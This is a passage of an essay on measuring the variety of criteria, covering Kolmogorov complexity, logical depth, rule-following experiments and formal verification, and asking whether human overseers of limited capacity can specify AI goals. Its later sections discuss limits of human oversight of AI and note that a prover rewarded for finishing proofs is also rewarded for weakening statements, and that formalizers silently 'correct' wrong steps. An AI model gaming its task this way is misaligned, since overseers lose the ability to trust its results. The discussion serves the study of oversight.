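The half-brackets mean that the logarithm is rounded up to a whole number.

As an example, let x be the first 640-digit string whose hash begins with 79 zeros. About 2⁷⁹ strings come before it in numerical order, so all but roughly the last 79 of its digits are zeros. Suppose the computer has the hash function built in, and that only two programs for x are worth considering, with these lengths and times:

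| Program | Length | Steps | Logarithm of steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try strings in order and print the first that passes | 60 bits | 2⁷⁹ × 4,000 | 91 | 151 |
| Print the zeros, then the 79 listed digits | 110 bits | 1,000 | 10 | 120 |

K(x) is then 60, from the searching program, but Kt(x) is 120, from the program that lists the digits.

A search method that Levin devised explains the use of the logarithm. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length l a share 2⁻ˡ of the time. A program of l bits that needs t steps finishes after about 2ˡ × t steps in total, which is 2 to the power l + log₂ t. In this search, one more bit of program length adds as much time as doubling the program's running time.

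Kt is also computable, unlike K. If a known program has a sum of 120, any better one must be shorter than 120 bits and stop within 2¹²⁰ steps, so there is a finite, though enormous, number of runs to try.

Kt is a poor measure of application effort because it mixes effort with length. If we add a criterion's length to the logarithm of the time needed for one verdict, the coin-tossed book scores over 3.6 million, even though it is easy to apply. A one-line criterion whose verdict takes 2⁹¹ steps scores at most a few hundred.

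Charles Bennett's logical depth keeps running time separate from program length. His first idea, quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), was to use the running time of the shortest program. This is unstable, because a tiny change can make a different program the shortest, and that program may be much faster or slower. A later version allows a margin. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) defines the depth of x with significance b as the shortest running time of any program for x that can be compressed by at most b bits.

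A string of ones is shallow. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) explains that a random string is also shallow, because a program can do little better than copy it out. The digits of π are deeper, according to *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), because a short program can produce them but needs some time to do so. Since the coin-tossed book is random, depth gives it a low score, which suits a measure of effort better than Kt's score of 3.6 million.

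The depth of a string can depend heavily on the margin. In the hash example, the program that lists the digits is 50 bits longer than the shortest one, so the depth of x is about 2⁹¹ steps for any margin below 50 bits and about 1,000 steps for any margin of 50 bits or more. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some sequences of strings, with a suitable margin for each string, the depth grows faster than any computable function, but adding one bit to each margin makes it computable.

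The two programs for x correspond to two ways of writing the same criterion. "The string must be 561 zeros followed by these 79 digits" accepts the same single string as "the first string whose hash begins with 79 zeros". Anyone can apply the explicit version at a glance, but somebody has to search for the digits before anyone can write it.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

Whoever wants a pass can also do the work. Suppose some of the ten soldiers are enemies of each other, and the criterion for a squad is "These men can form a rank in which no man stands next to an enemy". A checker working alone might have to try a great many ranks. If somebody produces a suitable rank, it serves as a certificate, and the checker only has to look at its nine pairs of neighbours.

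In computer science, NP is the class of criteria for which every passing case has a certificate that is short and quick to check, meaning that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the case. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes another such criterion, that some program of at most s bits prints the string x within t steps. The certificate is the program, which the checker runs for t steps.

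A squad that fails the test may have no such certificate, because there is no rank to show. An overseer who mainly wants to avoid wrong passes can fail every squad that arrives without a certificate, although some good squads will then fail only because nobody found them a rank.

Finding the certificate may still be very hard. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) measures a similar difficulty for mathematical proofs as the lowest Kt of any proof, given the statement. A very long proof counts as simple if a short program can quickly generate it from the statement.

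An interactive proof lets the checker ask questions. Suppose Mr. C insists that two sherries taste different, and the butler can't tell them apart. The butler can still check the claim. He tosses a coin out of sight to decide which sherry to pour, then asks Mr. C which it is. If the sherries were identical, Mr. C would be right half the time, and his chance of giving twenty correct answers in a row would be about one in a million.

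In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that, by this method, a checker with limited time who can toss coins and question a prover of unlimited power can verify exactly those statements that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. ("Reasonable" again means bounded by a fixed power of the size of the case.) This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. For example, the checker can verify that the first player can force a win in many kinds of board game with a limited number of moves. The checker need not trust the prover, because the probability of accepting a false statement is small, and further rounds of questions reduce it.

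Both methods need an exact statement to check. Twenty correct answers show that the sherries differ, but the host may not care whether they do. Similarly, if the host's instruction left out Mr. C's doctor's orders, a flawless proof that he will drink the sherry would not cover them either.

### Judging an outcome and finding one

Checking that a rank of ten men is in order of height takes nine comparisons, but putting them in that order takes more. The men can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and each comparison of two men can at best halve the number of arrangements still possible. Since 2²¹ is less than 3,628,800, any method needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, and the best methods need no more than 22.

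Now suppose the sergeant can't compare the men himself and can only show whole ranks to an officer, who answers pass or fail. If the sergeant tries the arrangements without repeating any, he will need about 1.8 million verdicts on average.

The same contrast appears in Ashby's search for one atom in the universe. Checking atoms one at a time is hopeless, but yes-or-no questions about whole groups find the atom in only 243 steps. The target is the same in both cases, and each answer gives at most 1 bit. The difference in effort depends on whether the criterion can be applied to groups or only to single atoms.

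Group questions work only if the problem can be divided. Ashby considers a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, and supposes that only one setting of the whole machine is right. There are 25⁵⁰ settings, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, and the searcher can tell whether each part is working, 25 trials per part are enough, or 1,250 in all. Ashby calls such a machine reducible and thinks reducibility is so common on earth that people usually take it for granted.

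The needles of Ashby's homeostat affect one another, so a searcher could not set its four switches one at a time. A hash function is an extreme case, because in a search for a text with a given hash, no part of the text can be right on its own.

An overseer can sometimes make a search much easier by reporting separately whether each clause of a criterion is met. Suppose ten independent clauses each pass half of all cases, and each concerns a different part of the outcome. The searcher can then fix one part at a time and needs about 20 trials on average, instead of about a thousand.

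Chance can also reduce the effort of finding an outcome, such as a large prime number. A computer can quickly check whether a number of 1,000 binary digits is prime, and about one in 700 such numbers is, so a random search will soon find one. Lu and Oliveira reported in 2022 that the fastest known method without chance took about 2^(n/2) steps to find a prime of n binary digits, which is far too many to carry out for n = 1,000. This is another example of Ashby's supplementation, with the random numbers supplying what the searcher lacks.

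Kt is more useful for this problem than for measuring the effort of a verdict. Lu and Oliveira explain that if some n-digit prime has a Kt of λ, Levin's search will find an n-digit prime in about 2^λ steps. The same reasoning applies to any criterion that is quick to check, so the lowest Kt among the passing outcomes sets an upper limit on the time needed to find one.

Nobody has proved that the hash puzzle is as hard as it seems. Goldberg and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that researchers still did not know whether problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard on typical inputs, or whether such hardness supports secure cryptography. The estimate of 6 × 10²³ hashes is therefore based on the best known method.

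### People learning and applying rules

When people apply a criterion, all three kinds of effort matter, and none can be calculated from the text alone. Psychologists have more often studied a related task, learning a rule from examples. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) describes an experiment in which 215 participants saw pictures of amoebas that differed in features such as the size, shape and shading of their nuclei. Participants were shown which amoebas belonged to a species and which did not, for a fixed time of 10 to 20 seconds. They then classified all the amoebas one by one.

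Feldman measured each rule by the number of feature terms in its shortest equivalent formula. "Large and shaded, or large and unshaded" reduces to "large", which has one term. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" can't be shortened, so it has four. Across 41 types of rule, people made more mistakes as this number rose.

People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was the species than when the larger group was. Swapping the labels changes neither the partition nor the length of the shortest formula, so neither measure can account for the difference. Formula length and the choice of labels together explained about half the variation in performance.

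Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but noted that it covered a restricted domain. Later work showed that the order of difficulty also depends on what people think they are doing. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) describes a 2013 experiment in which people told to look for rules tended to find the four-term rule relatively easy, while people with neutral instructions did not. Feldman's study leaves open whether someone who had the same rules in writing would find them hard to apply.

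In 2020, the economist Ryan Oprea studied the effort of applying rules by giving people rules to carry out. He represented each rule as an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. For example, a sergeant who walks along a rank to check whether the number of men wearing hats is even has to keep track of only two states. He would need seven to check whether the number is divisible by seven. According to Colliard and Georg, rules with more complex automata were harder for participants to carry out.

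*Choosing Complexity* (2026) reuses four of Oprea's rules and finds the same order of difficulty in its pilot sessions. It also reports that Oprea doubted the mistakes came from lack of effort, because people often failed far into a task and spent longer on the tasks they failed than on those they got right.

Colliard and Georg tested written regulations that were closer to real ones. They generated 38 sets of rules in the style of Basel I, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold. The rules assigned different risk weights to different kinds of asset. Each of 118 finance students received nine of the sets and had to calculate a bank's total risk-weighted assets under each, always using the same balance sheet.

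The students got 68.6% of the 1,062 answers right. The rate ranged from 37.5% for the hardest set of rules to 100% for the two easiest. When the length of the text was held constant, adding one rule to the average of about five lowered the chance of a correct answer from 68.6% to 53.8%. Length predicted mistakes when Colliard and Georg considered it alone, but not when they also accounted for the number of rules.

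In this experiment, the number of rules mainly increased mistakes, while the number of distinct terms, such as types of asset or risk weights, mainly increased the time taken. Correct answers took 132 seconds on average, and each additional distinct term added about 13 seconds at a given length. The number of distinct terms is roughly the information a checker would still have to take in if a machine did the rest of the calculation.

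People can also avoid some mistakes by taking more time. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of people making decisions in industrial tasks, found that people took longer on harder tasks and answered less accurately. Its results suggest that people first cope with added complexity by taking more time, and that accuracy drops more sharply once complexity passes a certain point.

The students' experiment was small, and its measures of complexity were strongly correlated, so it can't separate their effects very precisely. But evidence from real banks supports its result on length. HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren’t Necessarily More Complex* (2026) summarizes a later version of the work, which used a survey of banks about which rules cost them most. The number of rules accounted for 89% of the differences in cost, and length for almost none. Larger banks were more sensitive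 to the number of rules, and smaller banks to the range of concepts.

### The price of finer distinctions

If additional rules cause mistakes and expense, an author needs a way to decide when a distinction is worth drawing. *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995) treats this as an economic problem. More complex rules allow better control of behaviour, but people spend more to understand them before acting, and courts spend more to apply them afterwards.

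Suppose a factory's waste is equally likely to be mild, doing 20 units of harm, or toxic, doing 100. A simple law fines every discharge 60, the average harm. A more detailed law fines mild discharges 20 and toxic ones 100. The factory can pay 10 for a test to find out which kind it has.

| Benefit to the factory from discharging | What it does under the simple law | What it does under the finer law |
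|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Doesn't discharge | Doesn't test or discharge |
| 40 to 60 | Doesn't discharge | Tests, and discharges if the waste is mild |
| 60 to 80 | Discharges | Tests, and discharges if the waste is mild |
| Above 80 | Discharges | Discharges without testing |

The finer law changes behaviour only in the middle two rows. If the test cost more than 20, no factory would find it worthwhile, so the finer law would not affect discharges, although the court would still have to distinguish the two kinds of waste.

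Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that people subject to a law can skip learning details that don't matter to them, but the state can't when it applies the law. For example, most drivers can ignore complicated rules about routes for hazardous substances, while those who regularly carry such substances will learn them. The state has to classify each case that comes to court before it knows whether the law's distinctions affected anyone's behaviour.

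High spending on compliance therefore does not by itself show that a law is too complicated. Many people may be in the position of the factories in the middle rows, for whom the distinction is worth its cost. Kaplow finds that people also have the right incentive to acquire information in the simplest case, where they pay for all the harm they do and courts make no predictable errors. With errors or other complications, they may spend too much or too little on it.

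### Effort as a measure of variety

One argument for considering effort when measuring variety is that outcomes depend on the verdicts people actually reach. Kaplow notes that if a court assigned discharges to the two categories at random, the situation would be much as if the law had never distinguished them. Adding a rule to sort cases more finely may also cause so many mistakes that the sorting gets worse. A measure of the distinctions in the text would include all of them, even if nobody drew them correctly.

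Effort depends on the checker and the available tools. *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010) argues that tax software has removed computation as an obstacle to legislation, so a legislature could now adopt schedules with hundreds of different tax rates. Such a schedule would be much harder to apply with a pencil than with a computer, but the tax owed would be the same. The software doesn't remove all the effort, since the taxpayer still has to gather and enter the facts.

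Effort can also change with the wording while every verdict stays the same. If we measured variety by effort, the rule based on Fermat's last theorem and "Fail everything" would have had very different varieties for centuries, and the difference would have shrunk when Wiles published a proof. That seems strange for a measure of what a criterion does to outcomes.

Some limits don't depend on the checker. No computer can decide the halting problem for all programs, and no sergeant can confirm the height order with fewer than nine comparisons between pairs of men. The information a checker must take in is also a variety in Ashby's sense, but computing time and mistakes are not, because neither can be found by counting the members of a set.

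Treating effort as a demand on the checker's capacity is therefore more useful than treating it as the variety of the criterion. Ashby describes an ecologist with a fixed capacity who must choose between controlling virus infections and controlling bacterial ones. Checkers face the same kind of choice. A sergeant with time for twenty comparisons before a parade can confirm that two squads of ten are lined up by height, but not three, and a shorter command would not change that.

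## Whether a low-variety overseer can write an adequate specification

People have used Ashby's law to argue that there is a ceiling on human control of AI. They treat a group of people as the regulator, and the states of a growing AI system that call for a human decision as the disturbances. Suppose, generously, that the system's reports are truthful and that it refers only decisions that need human judgement to its overseers. Someone who spends a minute on each yes-or-no question can answer 480 in an eight-hour day, which is 480 bits. This person can keep up with 400 questions a day. But if the system grows and sends 4,000, each with its own right answer and nothing to soften the effect of a wrong one, then by Ashby's law at least 3,520 bits of variety remain in each day's outcome, however good the answers are.

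A few things could solve this problem. People might find ways to think faster. The number of important questions might stay the same while the system grows, though that would be lucky. Or the questions might stop because the overseers had stated the target in one finite message and the system needed nothing more from them.

Such a message is a specification, so the strength of the argument depends on how long the message would have to be. It could be short if the system's concepts were already close to human ones, but otherwise it might need as many bits as a description of a human brain. The system might then have to consult people, or simulations of people, about every major decision, and run more simulations as it grew.

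### Ashby's law in recent work on oversight

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states the law as a theorem and applies it to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It places the bottleneck in the information channel, because a regulator that can't receive information and send corrections fast enough will fail, however good its control rule is. It also holds that a regulator with fewer states than its environment can't neutralize every disturbance, but the example of the bacterium refutes this strong form of the law. Whether a person can regulate an AI system therefore depends much more on how many of the system's actions need different responses than on how many things each can do.

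*The CASE Framework* (2026), which concerns AI agents in companies, reports an argument from requisite variety against relying on a single audit, because agents keep choosing their own paths afterwards. It also cites practitioners who say that human review fails at the speed and scale of agents, and that machines should absorb the variety while people set the boundaries. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the same limit without mentioning Ashby. Highly autonomous systems act faster than people can react, and slowing them to their supervisors' pace would make them less useful.

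In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that control requires either immediate human judgement or a prior definition of what is allowed. An overseer who can't keep up with a system therefore has to set its limits in advance. Their example is a fuel injector pump, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise but can still be controlled because its designers can formalize every situation in which the limits need to apply. They think such controls are impossible to design if the context changes or if nothing constrains what the system may do, at least until researchers develop reliable formal models of the world.

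Setting boundaries in advance means writing a specification, and Ashby's law has no term for that work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it treats these two tasks separately. Requisite variety is one of its four conditions for control, but the condition applies to the system that pursues the goal, which need not be the person who sets it. On this account, someone with little variety could be in control by using a machine with a great deal. But that person must also be able to keep setting and resetting goals. This counts against relying on a single finite specification, since the people who wrote it may later want something else.

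### A short goal and a long proof

On the optimistic view, Ashby's law holds, but the overseer doesn't have to be the regulator. The overseer supplies a short criterion, and something else finds an outcome that meets it and proves that it does. Most of the selection then comes from what Ashby called supplementation.

Kleppmann (2025) made this case for software in *Prediction*. He expected language models to write proofs that programs are correct, and argued that it wouldn't matter if a model produced nonsense, because a proof checker would reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than the proofs.

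In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, using Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The statement of the theorem takes one line. Anyone who understands that line and trusts Lean's checker and the definitions behind the symbols can accept the theorem without reading the proof.

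### The argument under each measure

The pessimistic argument rests on the premises that the overseer can supply only a little variety and that an adequate specification needs more. Whether these premises are true depends on how one measures variety.

| Variety counted as | Can the overseer supply only a little? | Does an adequate specification need more? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
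| Length | Yes | Only if the target is long to describe to this reader | Whether the target is compressible |
| Distinctions | Yes, if the overseer can only pass or fail outcomes | No, two verdicts are enough | Whether the boundary is in the right place |
| Selection | No, a short text can be very strict | Often not, but it doesn't matter | Whether the interpreter is the expected one |
| Effort | Yes | Only if the overseer has to judge the outcomes personally | Whether the verdicts of others are correct |

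If variety is measured by description length, the first premise is easy to accept. Someone dictating at the rate of Ashby's general would produce 90 million bits in a working year of 250 days. A human brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, so dictating even one bit per synapse would take over a million years.

The second premise is doubtful. The counting argument supports it only for targets without much pattern, and the length of a specification also depends on what the reader has access to. If the reader can consult a particular woman, "Do only what she would approve of" is a short criterion, although a description of her would be very long. Similarly, "the second" was enough to identify a finished stamp. So an author may be able to specify even a target as complicated as a brain. But the criterion is laborious to apply, because every verdict requires her judgement, and at a minute each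 she can give 480 in an eight-hour day. A simulation of her might be faster, but somebody would have to establish that it judges as she would.

If variety is measured by distinctions drawn, the second premise fails, because two cells, acceptable and unacceptable, are enough to specify any acceptable set. Having too few distinctions does matter if the people or instruments reporting to the overseer can't tell good outcomes from bad ones, but the remedy is a better instrument rather than more verdicts.

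If variety is measured by how much selection a specification produces, the first premise is false, because one line can specify a hash with 79 leading zeros. The optimistic reply is strongest under this measure, but it depends on an interpreter that reads the line as its author expected. An interpreter with the wrong target will select for that target just as strictly.

If variety is measured by effort of application, the result depends on who or what judges the outcomes. An overseer who has to judge 4,000 outcomes a day can't do it, so the pessimistic argument holds as stated. If each outcome comes with a proof that a machine can check, the overseer doesn't have to judge any of them, but the statement being proved is then the weak point.

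The law of requisite variety limits an overseer who stays in the loop as a regulator or checker. It doesn't show that an overseer of limited capacity can't write an adequate specification. The optimistic reply is right about that, but it assumes that the short criterion is a good one.

### Writing an adequate text and knowing that it is adequate

An overseer might write an adequate specification and have no way to tell that it is adequate. The claim that a specification is adequate covers every reachable outcome that passes it, so one bad outcome refutes the claim, while any number of good ones may not prove it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) makes a similar contrast between testing software and proving things about it. A failing test produces a bug report that a person can read and check. A proof covers all cases, but a mistake in any of the definitions or models behind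 it may invalidate it.

Suppose an officer's criterion passes half of the squad's 3,628,800 arrangements. The officer spends a day judging 480 of those that pass, chosen at random, and finds them all acceptable. If more than 0.6% of the passing arrangements were unacceptable, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been less than 5%. But even 0.6% would be about 11,000 unacceptable arrangements, and a sergeant looking for the easiest way to pass may find one of them.

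Adequacy also requires that some reachable outcome passes, and this can be just as hard to establish, as it was for Fermat's rule.

Recognizing a good text can also be easier than writing one. Somebody who could never draft a building code may be able to pick the better of two, but only if they can follow both. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions and theorem statements, which a person had to audit by hand, were harder to produce than the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until an auditor could follow every line. A shorter but more cryptic text would have been even harder to audit.

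### How much people have to read

In formal verification, somebody writes a specification in a logical language, and a proof shows that a program meets it in every case. The specification, program and proof are all texts, so one can measure each and see how the work divides among them.

The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it has 8,700 lines of C code and 200,000 lines of proof, which took 20 person-years. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the kernel, reported in 2009 that its most abstract specification had about 4,900 lines, far fewer than the proof but more than half as many as the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the result as showing that the code does exactly what its specification requires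 for every input, but stresses that years of expert work on the specification came first.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are 180 million lines long according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but a billion according to Keles. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

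The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that, from each of 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input below 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are about 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test, but the property can be stated in one sentence.

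The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a model of how Linux behaves. They don't rule out other bugs. An image library that turned every photograph into a grey square would satisfy the property, unless one of the tests included an assertion about the picture. Claude also patched bugs it found, and the property alone wouldn't prevent a patch from removing a useful feature. The specification is adequate for someone who only wants the library not to crash under these conditions, but someone who wants the library to work would need to specify more.

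The length of that longer specification depends on what people want to guarantee. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging protocol Signal. They proved, among other things, that the two parties to a conversation can authenticate each other and that a stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker verified it against the approved specification.

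| What was verified | What people have to get right | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's last theorem | One line, plus the definitions it uses | 13 million lines |
| 123 libraries don't crash | One sentence for each of 239 entry points, plus a model of the processor and Linux | 180 million lines |
| seL4 does what its specification requires | About 4,900 lines, plus a model of C and the hardware | 200,000 lines |
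| Signal's security properties | About 26,000 lines, including a model of the processor | 6.5 million lines |

These figures support the optimistic reply, since the machine-checked part is always much longer than the part that people have to get right. Someone who read a line every ten seconds could finish the 26,000 lines for Signal in nine working days. But that is still far more than a single line, and finding the errors in a definition takes much longer than reading it.

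Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to choose a specification. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, somebody has to decide whether to prove memory safety or first-come-first-served order, whether to assume the computer can run out of memory, and which operations to treat as interruptible. A proof can be valid under any of these choices and still be about the wrong property.

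### Proved, but not what anyone meant

In late 2025, Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove a formal version of problem 124 from a collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The formal statement came from a public collection of formalized problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes that collection, reports that the statement included an extra hypothesis by mistake. An extra hypothesis weakens a theorem because the theorem then has to hold in fewer cases. Aristotle's proof happened not to use the hypothesis, so it also proved the statement without it, but the checker would have accepted a proof that relied on it.

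The error was worse in a case that Tolmach and Klaus take from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of systems that translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language. *FaithformBench* gave one system, Kimina, the deliberately wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). Kimina's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement cannot fail, and Lean will accept a proof of it. *FaithformBench* tested eight systems on 12,784 reasoning steps and altered versions of them. Among the systems trained specially for translation, those better at formalizing correct steps were also more likely to silently correct wrong ones.

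Other errors come from a mismatch between author and interpreter. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five sets of formal problems, found several problems whose meaning this rule had changed. Others left out half of the question, such as when the two sides of an inequality are equal. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found similar simplifications, including goals that covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers.

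Models of software can go wrong in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method by which several computers agree on a shared record. Claude's specification passed every check, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd. Such specifications by leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

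The most informative measurement comes from people who were trying hard to avoid mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, and reviewed each statement in depth. They then ran several AI audits, which found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements (22%). For another seven, the fault was in the published paper, which had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false.

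With only 50 statements, the underlying error rate could be from about 13% to 35%. The sample also leaned towards easy cases, since 36 of the 50 came from the lowest of five difficulty grades. If a specification had ten clauses and each independently had a 22% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only 8% of the time.

Machine-written statements do worse. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system for which Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. About a third of the accepted statements were therefore unfaithful, and an overseer relying on Lean alone would have missed all of them. Using a model to check faithfulness helps only partly. In another study they cite, on program specifications, model judges missed a quarter of the failures.

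In these results, the difficulty lay in recognizing an adequate text. More than a fifth of the statements were still wrong after human review, even though they were short enough to write, the language was exact, and Browning and colleagues included experts in both the mathematics and Lean.

Searching for proofs can help expose such errors. If a program quickly proves a famous open problem, or disproves an easy special case, the statement is probably wrong. *Formal Conjectures* reports that regular runs of automatic provers on its collection mostly reveal misstatements. An overseer with little capacity can then check only the few suspicious cases. Browning and colleagues corrected all 11 of their mistakes this way before release, and nobody has found another since.

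How useful this help is depends on what the searching system was rewarded for in training. Tolmach and Klaus point out that rewarding an agent for completing a proof also rewards it for weakening the statement. The overseer then needs a second system, or a person, with a reason to look for errors. Errors can also remain after a careful and open project. In October 2025, Succinct announced a joint effort to verify the core components of one of its products in Lean. Gunton later described both known limits of the verification and gaps discovered only afterwards.

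### Goals without a formal language

Most of what people want has no formal statement. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what it means for the engine to work, but there is no formula for a good seat, only guidelines, users' demands and matters of taste. One can still prove particular things about an interface, such as that it never crashes, but those proofs leave out most of what makes it good.

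In Lean, the text and the checker settle what the theorem means, so the main gap is between the text and what its author intended. A goal in ordinary language has that gap too, and its readers may also disagree about what it means, as the three models often did when applying OpenAI's model spec. This suggests that statements of informal goals would be wrong more often than the 22% that Browning and colleagues found.

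But ordinary readers can also repair a faulty text, which Lean never does. The seven theorems with missing assumptions appeared in a leading mathematics journal, and they probably misled few specialists, since most of the missing assumptions were trivial. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematical statements get their meaning from the surrounding material and from unwritten conventions. Likewise, a butler who knows about Mr. C's doctor will pour him water, whatever the host's note allows. So the error rate for formal statements may overstate how often an informal instruction leads to a bad result, if the reader shares the author's background and wants to help.

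The same kind of repair can hide a mistake. Kimina turned a false step into a provable statement, and someone who saw only the proof would have concluded that the step was sound. If a reader silently improves every instruction, the author also gets no warning before a case arises where they disagree about what counts as an improvement.

Errors in informal goals are harder to expose, too. A mathematician can often refute a bad statement with one small counterexample that every other mathematician will accept. A counterexample to a criterion such as "do what is good for humanity" may be a policy whose effects take decades to appear, and people may still disagree about it then. An automatic prover can't search for counterexamples to such a criterion, because it can't confirm that it has found one. A language model can suggest some, but a person has to judge them, so the limit of 480 judgements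 a day applies again.

The problem is less serious if the overseer can revise the criterion. The owner of a water bath who sets the wrong temperature can notice the mistake and reset the thermostat, so the owner doesn't have to prove beforehand that the setting is adequate. Similarly, the overseer only has to recognize a bad outcome and be able to undo it. If the first bad outcome is irreversible, the overseer has to find the mistake by reading the specification before anyone applies it.
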